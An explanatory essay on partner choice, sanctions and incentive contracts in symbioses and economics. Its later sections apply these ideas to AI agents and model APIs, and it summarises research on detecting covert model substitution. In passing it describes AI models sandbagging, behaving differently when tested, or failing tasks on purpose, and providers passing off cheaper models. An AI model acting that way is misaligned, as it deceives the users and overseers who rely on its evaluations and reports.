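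Pea plants seem to take the alternatives into account. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* (2026) reports that the severity of sanctions against a weaker strain depends on its share of the nodules, and that it may escape sanctions if it occupies most of them. The paper's explanations include that the plant compares nodules across the whole root system, or that it applies a threshold that depends on its overall supply of carbon and nitrogen. Either would make sense for a plant that invests in the best partners it has, and the plant would not need to detect cheating.

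Kiers and colleagues saw harsher sanctions in soybeans given nitrate, but this may not mean that those plants singled out poor nodules. Oono and colleagues describe the result as a proportional cut, in which good and poor nodules both shrank and the bacteria in both reproduced less. A plant with less need for nodules of any kind could produce that pattern without punishing the poor ones.

### The exchange of 2011

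Toby Kiers, Ford Denison and two colleagues objected to the contract-theory paper in a letter to the same journal, and Weyl and colleagues answered them point by point.

One objection was that many symbionts share a single host. Feedback through the health of the whole plant then gives each of them little reason to cooperate, as in the model of ten strains on one plant. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* (2022) expresses the problem in a formula for what a symbiont gets back from its host:

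$$\text{feedback} = Rbx + (1-R)\bar{b}x$$

Here $b$ is the symbiont's own cooperation, $\bar b$ is the average cooperation, $x$ is how much cooperation benefits the host, and $R$ is how closely related the symbionts on a host are. A tenth of the weight falls on the symbiont's own behaviour if $R$ is 0.1, and all of it does if $R$ is 1.

Weyl and colleagues replied that a plant is modular, so it can cut back individual shoots, flowers or roots. Plants do this after physical damage or when resources run short, whether or not a symbiont is involved. If each nodule holds a single strain, its bacteria bear the full consequences of their own failure, much as if $R$ were 1. They accept that the argument is weaker when several symbionts share one module, as when several moths lay eggs in a yucca flower. They argue that feedback can still work in that case if a single cheating moth does enough damage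 to make the plant abort the flower, because cooperative moths escape whenever no cheater has used their flower.

This reply makes feedback much more plausible in legumes, but it also narrows the disagreement. Many biologists call it a sanction when a plant starves one nodule and feeds the next. Kiers and her co-authors described the host's response as only "an efficient way of distributing resources", with the harm to poor partners as a side effect. Weyl and colleagues agreed, and said they call this partner fidelity feedback while their critics call it host sanctions.

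Other researchers who use the word "sanctions" describe the process in similar terms. According to Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012), plants direct resources to the tissues and symbionts that benefit them most, and uncooperative symbionts lose out as a by-product. The language of punishment has still persisted. *Measured sanctions* says in its full title that legumes detect differences in cooperation and "punish accordingly", although its experiment varied how much nitrogen the bacteria could fix, not how willing they were to fix it.

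The letter also accused the contract theorists of getting the biology wrong, in part by confusing nitrogen gas with the ammonia that bacteria make from it. Weyl and colleagues denied this and objected that the argon experiment assumes plants cannot measure nitrogen gas. If plants can, the soybeans might have been responding to the altered air rather than to the failure of their bacteria. The reply offers no evidence that plants can do this, so the objection is weak.

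Whether or not they call it punishment, both sides describe a response that does not depend on judging the partner's effort. They disagree about its history, particularly whether cheaters have shaped it.

### Ants that may have no reason to cheat

*Cordia nodosa*, a small tree of the Amazon rainforest, houses ants in domatia, which are hollow swellings on its stems. Each new shoot carries one domatium and a whorl of leaves. The ant *Allomerus octoarticulatus* raises its young in the domatia and patrols new shoots, attacking insects that eat the leaves.

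Edwards, Hassall and colleagues (2006), in *Selection for protection in an ant-plant mutualism*, cut leaves from shoots that ants were patrolling, to simulate a failure of the patrols. The domatia (the ants' housing) on those shoots died more often and grew less than domatia on uncut shoots. This penalty too was a false positive, because the ants had done their job.

Douglas Yu, an ecologist at the University of East Anglia, and his colleagues called it a host sanction, but the mechanism they proposed involves no judgement of the ants. The plant's growth ties each domatium, where the ants live, to the leaves beside it, so the domatium fails when the leaves do. Under the stricter definition in the 2010 paper, which Yu also co-wrote, this would count as feedback rather than a sanction.

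The penalty was a weak deterrent in the short run. Most leaves escaped heavy damage even without patrols, so ants that stayed inside would usually have kept their housing. As an invented example, suppose patrolling lowers the chance of losing a domatium from 20% to 5%, and a domatium is worth 10 units to the colony. The patrol then saves 1.5 units on average. If it uses up 2 units, the colony does better by not patrolling, even though the plant penalises every failure.

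Edwards and colleagues found that patrolling increases an ant colony's reproduction once the colony and its plant have passed a minimum size. Both reach that size only if the ants keep patrolling, so a colony that stopped to save effort would have fewer offspring later.

That calculation counts patrolling as a cost. Frederickson, Ravenscraft and colleagues (2012), in *The Direct and Ecological Costs of an Ant-Plant Symbiosis*, tested this in the same species. They planted 52 saplings in a Peruvian rainforest, gave half of them ant colonies, and used mosquito nets to keep leaf-eating insects away from half of each group. If defending the plant limits colony growth, colonies should grow larger on the protected plants. After nearly a year, colonies averaged 817 workers on exposed plants and 495 on protected ones, the opposite of that prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant.

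Frederickson and colleagues suggest that the ants defend the plant while looking for food. Workers on young leaves collect food that the plant produces there, and they eat at least some of the insects they attack. If so, a colony that stopped patrolling would go hungry even without a penalty. But the experiment can't rule out that patrolling burdens the colony. Only nine groups of plants remained in the analysis, and ants patrolled the leaves in large numbers even under the nets, so a burden that stays the same however much the ants patrol would not have shown up.

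### Are cheaters common enough to matter?

Megan Frederickson argues more broadly that if cheaters are rare, a host gains little from a special defence against them, so the responses biologists call sanctions probably evolved for some other purpose. Her work with the ants offers a reason why cheaters might be rare. A partner benefits from withholding a service only if providing it would reduce the partner's own survival or reproduction, and many animals pollinate flowers or spread seeds simply by feeding. Frederickson and colleagues therefore expect selection for cheating to be uncommon among these animals.

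By contrast, Steidinger and Bever (2014), in *The Coexistence of Hosts with Different Abilities to Discriminate against Cheater Partners*, call both cheating and discrimination against cheaters ubiquitous in partnerships between species. Jandér and Herre consider sanctions critical wherever providing the service takes time or resources, and the active fig pollinators they studied do spend time pollinating. Cheaters may also be rare because hosts penalise them, in which case their rarity today is weak evidence of how common they were when the penalties evolved.

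But a response that removed every cheater would no longer benefit the host once they were gone. If it had any downside for the host, selection could then weaken it until cheaters returned, unless mutation or migration kept supplying new ones. Feedback doesn't have this problem, because a plant gains by shedding unproductive parts even without cheaters. Drought, disease and insects will always make some parts unproductive.

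The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cheater. *Cheaters must prosper* argues for defining cheaters by relative fitness, under which a cheater must be able to spread and erode the benefits of the partnership. A strain that fixes little nitrogen and also reproduces poorly would not qualify. Oono and colleagues note that many inefficient strains are simply defective and will rarely become common enough to be a problem. Counting every poor partner as a cheater therefore overstates the number of cheaters.

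Some theory also supports the view that feedback can be enough. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* describes a stable exchange between plants and root fungi with no mechanism against cheating. However, the model links the fitness of one plant to that of one fungus, so it leaves out the competition among strains that favours cheating in a legume.

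### Cutting off an AI agent

None of these biologists discusses AI, but the distinction also applies to a user who divides work among several agents. A user who sends each job to the agent with the best record for the price acts like the plant that invests only where it gets a return. The user needs to know only each agent's results and prices, not its intentions.

Agents that did their best will also lose work under this rule. An agent may lose work because a faulty test rejected its good code, like the ants whose leaves the researchers cut, or because a cheaper model has become good enough, like the efficient bacteria when the beans received nitrate. If several agents build one piece of software together and the user replaces the whole team, a careful agent is replaced along with a careless one, like a cooperative moth whose flower another moth has overloaded.

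The user makes a mistake only if they treat the lost work as proof of shirking, for example by reporting the agent for sandbagging or retraining it to stop behaviour it never showed.

If an agent holds back but is still the best available, a user concerned only with the next job will keep it. A user who drops it to discourage holding back must accept worse work for a time, which makes sense only if the agent could have done better.

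## When can a good partner be chosen in advance?

Dropping a partner after it has failed comes too late to prevent the loss, because the plant has already built the nodule and the user has already paid for the weak code. Choosing a better partner at the start would avoid that loss, but this is possible only if the partner's quality shows before the exchange begins or its past behaviour predicts what it will do next.

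### What the chooser needs to see

Biologists long explained cooperation between species mainly by repeated encounters, in which a partner that cheats can suffer for it later. Bull and Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*, added partner choice to explain cooperation between partners that meet only once. Here, one side can favour cooperative partners over uncooperative ones "in advance of any possible exploitation".

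Few cases clearly meet this condition. Bull and Rice suggested figs and yuccas, but these plants impose sanctions only after the insect has laid its eggs. *Let the Right One In* (Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues, 2011) points out that hardly anyone had described how a host could choose in advance. Because of that gap, people began to use "partner choice" more broadly, to include sanctions.

Hammerstein and Noë describe a songbird, the lazuli bunting, in which the relevant quality is visible. Some older males let a yearling male settle beside their territory. The yearling attracts a female who mates with both males, and he then helps to raise chicks that may be the older male's. But he might also mate with the older male's own partner, so the older male accepts only yearlings with the dullest plumage, which she would almost certainly reject. A yearling can hardly fake this quality, because the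 dull plumage itself makes him safe to have nearby.

### Peas that admit every strain

A pea plant has no such clue, because rhizobia fix nitrogen only once they are inside a nodule. Several studies had reported that legumes choose good strains in advance. Westhoek and colleagues, in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, doubted this because the strains in those studies differed in traits other than nitrogen fixation as well. A strain that swims faster or sticks better to roots will fill more nodules even if the plant has no preference.

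They therefore made two strains that differed only in fixation. To make the non-fixing strain, they took a strain that fixes nitrogen in peas and disabled *nifH*, a gene essential for fixation. They also added marker genes so that a stain would turn one strain's nodules magenta and the other's blue, and repeated the test with the colours swapped. About 40 plants received the fixing and non-fixing strains in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 or 10:1. After three weeks, each plant had 183 nodules on average.

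Peas showed no ability to choose the fixing strain, whose share of the nodules closely matched its share of the mixture. Plotting the first share against the second would give a slope of 1 through the origin if peas made no choice, and the measured slope was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.02).

The peas admitted both strains alike, but once the nodules had formed, the plants in effect fed the fixing ones more. On plants that had received equal numbers of each strain, the fixing nodules averaged 1.20 square millimetres in area and the non-fixing ones about 0.52. Plants with a higher proportion of fixing nodules also formed fewer nodules in total, probably because working nodules inhibit the formation of new ones.

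Westhoek and colleagues argue that checking results is a more lasting defence than checking credentials. Nitrogen fixation depends on many genes, and a mutation in any of them could spoil it. A plant that evolved to recognise one faulty gene would keep out that mutant but not mutants with other faults, and bacteria evolve much faster than peas. Strains could also evolve false signals. A response to missing nitrogen works against any fault, including ones that have not yet arisen.

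The signals that rhizobia exchange with a root help to keep out pathogens and may help to match strains to suitable hosts. But the genes for these signals are separate from the genes for fixation, so a strain can lose the ability to fix nitrogen and still signal normally. The experiment tested only one fault, a complete failure to fix nitrogen caused by a single gene. Peas might be able to detect some other faults in advance, though the researchers think this unlikely.

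### Cleaner fish and their clients

On coral reefs, the cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off other fish, called its clients. It may also cheat by biting off a client's mucus or healthy tissue. A client can visit the same cleaner many times, so it learns what service to expect. Westhoek and colleagues say this is why partner choice works on the reef but not in the root.

According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, clients that live within reach of several cleaners typically swim off after a cleaner bites them, while residents with access to only one usually chase it. Hammerstein and Noë report that the residents get worse service. Cleaners can also learn to favour clients that might leave. When Bshary and Grutter (2002) used plates to represent the two kinds of client, the cleaners soon inspected the "choosy" plates before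 the "resident" ones.

Swimming off after a bite protects a client fish only on later visits. Watching a cleaner with other clients beforehand could spare it the first bite. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* describes an experiment in which clients spent more time beside a cleaner they had seen cooperating than beside one they had not seen interact with a client. The clients may have been attracted to the good cleaner or merely wary of the unknown one.

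Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) report in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* that cleaners from reefs with many fish generally cooperate more when other clients are watching. But some cleaners occasionally give small residents a pleasant rub, which draws bystanders closer, and then bite the bystanders. In these cases, the good service that bystanders see does not predict how the cleaner will treat them.

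### Letting partners sort themselves

A host that can't see a partner's quality may still be able to set entry conditions that only good partners find worth meeting. Economists call this screening. The host moves first by setting the terms, and it never needs to learn which partners are good, whereas in signalling the partner moves first by spending effort or resources to prove its quality.

The main example in Archetti and colleagues is the bobtail squid, which houses the glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* in a light organ. The light probably helps hide the squid from predators by cancelling its shadow. Producing light takes about 20% of a bacterium's metabolic capacity, and mutants that don't glow grow faster in the laboratory. Yet researchers have found only glowing strains in the squid.

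Archetti and colleagues suggest that the squid's chemistry keeps the dark strains out. Enzymes in the light organ can turn oxygen into compounds that are toxic to bacteria. Glowing bacteria make light with luciferase, an enzyme that uses up oxygen, leaving less to be turned into these compounds. The reaction that benefits the squid therefore also lets the bacteria survive there. Mutants that can't glow normally are three to four times worse at colonising the squid.

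The general model has two conditions. Let $w$ be the reward a host offers, $e$ the work it demands, and $A$ what a partner would gain by staying independent. The work costs a good partner $v(e)$ and a poor one $k$ times as much, where $k$ is greater than 1. Only good partners accept if:

$$u(w) - v(e) \ge A \quad\text{and}\quad u(w) - k\,v(e) < A$$

Here $u(w)$ is the reward's value to the partner. In the paper's worked example, $u(w) = w$ and $v(e) = e^2$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $A = 1$ and $k = 2$, and that the host demands $e = 2$ for a reward of 5. A good partner gains 5 − 4 = 1, the same as it would alone, so any small extra reward persuades it to join. A poor partner would get 5 − 8 = −3, so it stays away.

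If a poor partner is better than none, the host can add an easier job. The rewards must then be far enough apart that good partners don't take the easy job. With equal numbers of good and poor partners, and each unit of work worth 4 to the host, the model gives these terms:

| Option | Work | Reward | Good partner gains | Poor partner gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard job | 2 | 5.44 | 1.44 | −2.56 |
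| Easy job | 0.67 | 1.89 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Staying independent | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Again, a small extra reward would break the ties. Good partners now gain 0.44 more than they would alone. Economists call this extra an informational rent, and the host provides it because it can't tell the partners apart.

Screening might also explain why some acacia trees attract better ants than others. In two species that offer plenty of food and housing, at least 95% of trees house ants that defend them. In two species that offer less, 40–60% of trees house ants that don't defend them. Archetti and colleagues suggest that the trees offering more set up a contest that good defenders tend to win. A branch grows faster when ants protect it, which lets their colony grow large enough to kill its rivals.

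The evidence for screening is still indirect. Archetti and colleagues propose letting bacteria evolve alongside squid that don't make the toxic compounds, to see whether dark strains take over. Legume roots produce such compounds when rhizobia arrive, and some biologists think this controls which bacteria enter. But the compounds evidently didn't keep the non-fixing mutants out of the peas. A likely reason is that rhizobia can survive entry without fixing nitrogen, whereas bacteria entering the squid survive only if they can carry out the reaction that makes their light.

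Screening also does not solve the problem of hidden action, as Archetti and colleagues acknowledge. Once inside, a dark bacterium could live off the safer conditions its glowing neighbours create. In 2011, Archetti and colleagues saw no sign that the squid could single out and punish dark strains. Five years later, Hammerstein and Noë reported that the squid does remove dark bacteria from the light organ, though researchers did not fully understand how. Even the best-known case of screening may therefore rely partly on sanctions.

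### Choosing an AI agent

Testing an AI agent before buying or releasing it is a form of partner choice, although the biologists don't make this comparison. Unlike the pea, the buyer can watch the agent do sample work before committing to it. The result is useful only if the real work resembles the sample and the agent behaves the same way afterwards. Its behaviour may differ because the developer updates the model, the provider cuts the computation it uses, or the model treats tests differently from real work, sometimes because it has an incentive to do badly on them.

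A buyer could also use screening. Suppose the buyer pays 5 for each piece of code that passes a demanding set of checks, and nothing otherwise. A seller with a strong agent spends 4 on computing to pass, while a seller with a weak agent spends 8 because it needs many more attempts. Only the first seller will take the job. This works if passing the checks requires the skill the buyer wants, as a bacterium must make light to survive in the squid. If a weak agent can write code that passes the checks for less than 5 but is otherwise of little use, sellers with weak agents will take the job too.

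Many buyers rely on sellers' promises instead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied promises in a laboratory game in *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*. A sender with 10 yuan chose how much to pass on, the experimenters tripled it, and two responders each declared how much they would return. In some rounds the sender chose between the responders, and in others a computer picked one at random. In some versions the declarations were binding.

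When senders could choose their partner, responders promised more, senders passed on more money, and responders returned more. Binding promises alone did not significantly increase the amount that senders passed on, but they strengthened the effect of choice. When promises were not binding, responders could return less than they had promised. A buyer comparing advertised benchmark scores is in a similar position, because the seller has made a promise but hasn't yet delivered the work.

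### When the seller changes the model

Many people use AI models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider's computers and receive text back. The provider could advertise one model and answer with a cheaper one, much like the agent in Sreenivas and Larson's setup that covertly picks a cheaper model.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested 24 combinations of model and service, with eight models on each of three popular services. They used a method called fingerprinting, in which they sent each combination a set of carefully designed questions and compared the answers with a database of known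 models.

Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. In a controlled trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, so errors alone are unlikely to explain eleven mismatches. At least four of the mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model from the same company, so not all were downgrades.

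Some substitutions would be hard to notice in ordinary use. One service advertised GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues tested the two models separately:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 44.61% | 42.93% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 14.44% | 3.33% |

A buyer who checked only the science questions would see almost no difference and have little reason to switch.

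A service can also provide the right model but return poor results. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity check on all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, averaged about 37% across them, compared with 83.82% through Google's official API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have saved money by limiting how much the model could reason before answering, though they could not confirm this. If so, the model was capable of better answers than it gave, and checking its identity would not reveal that its reasoning had been limited.

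Price did not predict how far accuracy fell across the 24 combinations, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues compare the situation to what economists call a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Buyers therefore won't pay extra for quality, and honest sellers struggle to recover the cost of providing it.

The problem extends beyond shadow APIs. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to models from several companies through one account. They found silent model substitutions, departures from advertised prices and conversations in which the model lost track of earlier information. To test memory, they told the model a preference, changed it midway through a 25-turn conversation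 and asked for it at the end. A gateway that drops old messages to save money would fail this test even if it used the right model.

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, so the test first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look out of place.

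With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in API fees, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services in at most 6.9% of trials. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But when answers were long, the test almost never caught one version of the advertised model's predecessor, even when that version handled a quarter of the requests. The test also needs a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on models that developers keep private.

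The test can also produce false positives. One service that openly adds its own instructions to customers' requests failed 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones, though it may have been running the right model.

Providers can also behave well only when they suspect a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and answer them with the advertised model. Like a cleaner fish that behaves well when watched, it would build a good record, but that record would be weak evidence of the service other customers get. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) likewise concludes that audits based only on a model's output offer limited protection against realistic substitution.

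Like the reef's resident clients, customers who can't use the official service have fewer places to go if the service they get is poor. Other customers can switch, but only if they notice a difference. A provider that passes a test may also switch models later, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who must use a shadow API to test it beforehand and then repeat a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests.

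## How strong must a penalty tied to results be?

Retesting a seller helps only if the buyer responds when the results get worse. Usually the buyer pays less or takes the work elsewhere. Either response deters an agent from holding back only if the agent expects to lose more than it saves in effort. The penalty needed depends mainly on how much the results improve with effort. If effort makes little difference, the penalty must be large, and much of it falls on agents that did their best.

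### The penalty for one failure

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.9 if it makes an effort and 0.6 if it doesn't. Effort costs it 3. The principal sees only success or failure, and imposes a penalty $D$ for each failure. Counting its effort, an agent that tries loses $3 + 0.1D$ per task on average, while one that doesn't try loses $0.4D$. Trying is the better choice if:

$$3 + 0.1D \le 0.4D, \quad\text{or}\quad 0.3D \ge 3$$

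The penalty must therefore be at least 10. An honest agent, one that always tries, still fails one task in ten, so with a penalty of 10 it loses 1 per task on average.

In general, if effort costs $c$ and raises the probability of success from $p_L$ to $p_H$, the penalty must be at least $c/(p_H - p_L)$. Throughout the table, the cost of effort is 3 and the honest agent's success rate is 90%.

| Success rate without effort | Smallest penalty that works | Honest agent's average loss per task |
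|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 1 |
| 80% | 30 | 3 |
| 85% | 60 | 6 |
| 89% | 300 | 30 |

An agent will accept these terms only if its pay covers both its effort and the penalties it can expect. In the 60% row, that means basic pay of at least 4 per task. With basic pay of 4, the agent would owe the principal 6 after a failure, which an agent with no money can't pay. The principal must instead pay 10 for a success and nothing for a failure, which keeps the difference between them at 10. Average pay then rises from 3 to 9 in the 60% row, and to 54 in the 85% row, although the effort still costs the agent only 3.

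When payments must be this high, a principal may not ask for effort. In the 60% row, effort adds 0.3 successes per task, so it is worth its cost of 3 whenever a success is worth at least 10. But a principal who must pay 9 for effort, and could otherwise pay nothing, will want it only if a success is worth at least 30.

The problem disappears if the agent is rich enough and doesn't mind risk. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a survey of the work behind that year's economics prize, describes a "franchise contract" in which the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps everything the work earns. The agent then bears the loss from a failure that the principal would otherwise have borne, so it tries whenever the expected gain justifies the effort. A large AI company could accept such terms, but a bacterium has no wealth to cover the fee.

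Penalties can also harm the principal. A fig tree that aborts a fig loses the seeds inside it, whereas an employer who withholds pay keeps the money. In *Costly Rewards and Punishments*, Xu Lee (2019) finds that when rewards and punishments are both costly, the least costly scheme sometimes uses both, for example when the agent has an outside option.

The same arithmetic may help explain why some *Ficus popenoei* wasps carry no pollen, even though a wasp alone in a fig loses about a third of its offspring without it. Most of these wasps share a fig, so bringing pollen helps a wasp's own offspring much less than it did in the experiment with lone wasps.

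### Which failures are evidence of low effort

In the 60% row, an agent that doesn't try is four times as likely to fail as one that does (0.4 against 0.1). Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. If $L$ is the likelihood ratio of a failure, then at the smallest penalty that works:

$$\text{honest agent's average loss} = \frac{c}{L-1}$$

This gives a loss of 3/(4 − 1) = 1 in the 60% row. In the 85% row, $L$ is 1.5, so the loss is 3/(1.5 − 1) = 6. The honest agent loses less when a failure provides stronger evidence.

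In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) extended this idea to any range of results. Under the best contract, penalties and bonuses are proportional to how strongly the result indicates that the agent broke or kept the agreement, adjusted for the agent's dislike of risk.

Oddly, this means a better result can deserve lower pay. Suppose hard-working salespeople sell about 120 units in a boom and 80 in a slump, while those who slack sell about 110 and 70. If the employer can't tell which market a salesperson faced, sales of 110 are evidence of slacking and sales of 80 are evidence of hard work. Holmström considers such contracts unrealistic. They would fail partly because a salesperson could hide or destroy some sales to earn more, just as an AI agent could fail a few tasks on purpose.

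The 1979 paper is best known for the informativeness principle, which holds that an extra piece of information is worth using in a contract if, and only if, it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result alone does not. For example, suppose that in the 85% row a server fault ruins 5% of tasks regardless of effort. The honest agent then fails 5% of tasks because of the server and 5% for other reasons, while an agent that doesn't try fails 5% because of the server and 10% for other reasons. If the principal can tell from a log which failures the server caused, it can excuse those and penalise the rest. The penalty must still be 60, because effort still prevents five failures in a hundred tasks, but the honest agent's average loss falls from 6 to 3.

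In Holmström's example, a repairman earns more when a machine breaks down because of a part outside his control than when a part he looks after fails. Even very noisy information has some value if it costs nothing to collect, because the contract can give it a small weight. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, several studies use the principle to test whether chief executives' pay is efficient, by looking for informative signals that their contracts ignore.

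The principle also implies that some details of a bad result should not affect the penalty. If locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes, an insurer can't tell from the amount stolen whether the householder locked it. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge the householder a fixed sum for any burglary and cover the rest of the loss. Similarly, if an AI agent's effort affects only whether its code fails, a penalty that grows with the damage adds risk without improving the incentive.

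As in the gold mine, forgiving every failure would remove the incentive, even when every agent that fails is honest. Forgiving some failures at random doesn't help honest agents. If the principal forgives half of all failures at random, a penalty of 10 no longer deters anyone and must rise to 20 to work. The honest agent then faces a penalty half as often but twice as large, and still loses 1 per task on average. Forgiveness makes the honest agent better off only if the principal can identify failures that were probably not the agent's fault, as with the server log.

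### Rare and severe penalties

If strong evidence protects honest agents, a principal might penalise only results so bad that an honest agent would almost never produce them. James Mirrlees worked out this idea in 1975 and published it in 1999. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) showed that, under certain conditions, such contracts can come as close as the principal likes to the outcome that would be possible if the principal could see the agent's effort.

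To see why, suppose each agent's score follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Not trying lowers the average score by one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The principal penalises any score below a cut-off. Penalties are measured by how bad they are for the agent, not in money, and effort is as bad for the agent as a penalty of 3, as before.

| Cut-off, in standard deviations below the honest average | Honest agents below it | Smallest penalty that works | Honest agent's average loss |
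|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 22 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 140 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2,276 | 0.07 |

As the penalty gets harsher and the cut-off more lenient, the honest agent's average loss shrinks towards zero. Holmström explains that, with this distribution, very low scores are very strong evidence of whether an agent tried. With a cut-off four standard deviations below the honest average, agents that don't try are about 43 times as likely as honest agents to fall below it.

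This works only if there is no limit to what the agent can lose. If the principal can impose a loss of at most 20, it cannot use even a cut-off two standard deviations below the honest average, because that requires a penalty of 22. If the limit is below 7.8, no scheme based on the score can make the agent try. If the limit is exactly 7.8, the principal must set the cut-off half a standard deviation below the honest average, which penalises 31% of honest agents.

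Holmström limited the size of the penalty in the 1979 model, because an agent can't pay more than it owns. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that contracts in modern societies do not look quite like Mirrlees's, and that later research focused on cases where extreme punishment is impossible.

Rare, severe penalties also require the principal to know exactly how common extreme bad luck is. Suppose a fault the principal doesn't know about ruins one task in a thousand, whatever the agent does. With the cut-off at four standard deviations, honest agents would face the penalty of 2,276 about thirty times as often as planned. Their average loss would be about 2.3 per task instead of 0.07, which is higher than with the least extreme cut-off in the table.

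### A relationship worth keeping

An agent with no money can still lose future work. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) worked out how good a job must be for the threat of dismissal to prevent shirking.

In their model, effort costs a worker $e$ per month, and an employer catches a shirker with probability $q$ per month and fires them. Let $V_E$ be the value to the worker of having the job, counting all future pay and effort, and $V_U$ the value of being unemployed. Shirking saves $e$ but risks losing the difference between the two, so the worker doesn't shirk if:

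$$q(V_E - V_U) \ge e$$

To find the wage this requires, Shapiro and Stiglitz treat a job like an investment. At a monthly interest rate $r$, its return is the wage $w$ minus effort, minus the expected loss from the job ending for other reasons, which happens with probability $b$:

$$rV_E = w - e - b(V_E - V_U)$$

Combining the two gives the no-shirking condition:

$$w \ge rV_U + e + \frac{(r+b)e}{q}$$

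The first two terms are enough to make the worker accept the job. The last term is extra pay that makes the job worth keeping. Suppose $e$ is 3, $r$ is 0.01, $b$ is 0.02 and unemployment is worth nothing. An employer who catches 10% of shirkers each month must pay 3.9, and one who catches 2% must pay 7.5. The wage also rises with $b$, because workers who expect to leave soon have less to lose from being fired.

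Employers in this model fire only workers who really shirked, whereas a principal who sees only results will also dismiss unlucky ones. Returning to the 60% row, suppose the principal dismisses an agent after any failure. Future work must then be worth at least 10 to the agent, the same figure as the smallest penalty. If other work is worth nothing and the agent is perfectly patient, pay of 4 per task is enough:

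- An honest agent gains 1 per task after effort and lasts ten tasks on average, so it gains 10 in total.
- An agent that never tries keeps the whole 4 but lasts only 2.5 tasks on average, so it also gains 10.

A principal who could only pay a bonus of 10 for each success would spend an average of 9 per task. Threatening dismissal costs less because an agent with no money to lose now can still lose its future earnings. In the 85% row, pay must rise to 9 per task under the threat of dismissal, compared with 54 under the bonus.

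The threat of dismissal fails if the agent can replace the lost work at once. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that workers in their model would shirk under full employment, because a fired worker would immediately find another job at the same wage. With the figures above, no unemployment benefit and a 10% monthly chance of catching a shirker, the wage needed to prevent shirking rises from 9.3 when 10% of workers are unemployed to 15.3 when 5% are. An AI provider with thousands of other customers may likewise have little to lose from one dismissal. A damaged reputation would add to the loss, but Shapiro and Stiglitz exclude this by assuming that all workers are identical, so being fired carries no stigma.

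*A biological employment model of reproductive inequality* (Bowles and Hammerstein, 2023) adapts this kind of model to birds. The employer is a dominant male, such as an older lazuli bunting that has let a yearling settle beside his territory. He can't force the younger male to feed the chicks, which either male may have fathered. But if he fathers fewer of them, the younger male has more reason to feed them.

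Suppose, with invented numbers, that the younger male brings enough food for two chicks when the dominant male fathers 80% of the brood. On average, the dominant male gets 1.6 offspring and the younger one 0.4. If the dominant male fathers only half, the younger male brings enough for five, and each gets 2.5. The younger male might have stayed for 0.4 if he could do no better elsewhere, but the dominant male gains by letting him father more. Bowles and Hammerstein call the amount above what he could get elsewhere a rent, and compare it to a wage higher than the worker would need to accept the job.

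The comparison with Shapiro and Stiglitz holds only partly. Both the worker and the young bird receive more than they could get elsewhere, but the worker works hard for fear of dismissal, while the bird feeds the chicks because more of them are his. The bird model needs no threat of eviction, and in that respect it is closer to payment by results.

### When the principal is tempted to cheat

Instead of paying extra, an employer could ask workers for a deposit and keep it if they shirk. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that many workers couldn't afford the deposit, and that the employer would be tempted to accuse honest workers to keep it. Promising higher wages later similarly tempts the employer to fire workers just before those wages are due. A user who alone decides whether an AI agent's code is acceptable could likewise reject good code to avoid paying.

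Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studied agreements that no court enforces and that each side keeps only because it values the relationship. This limits how large a reward or penalty either side can credibly promise. If future dealings are worth 40 in total to the two parties, a difference of 10 between the pay for success and the pay for failure is credible, but a difference of 60 is not, because one side would rather end the relationship than pay it. In the 85% row, no such agreement could make the agent try.

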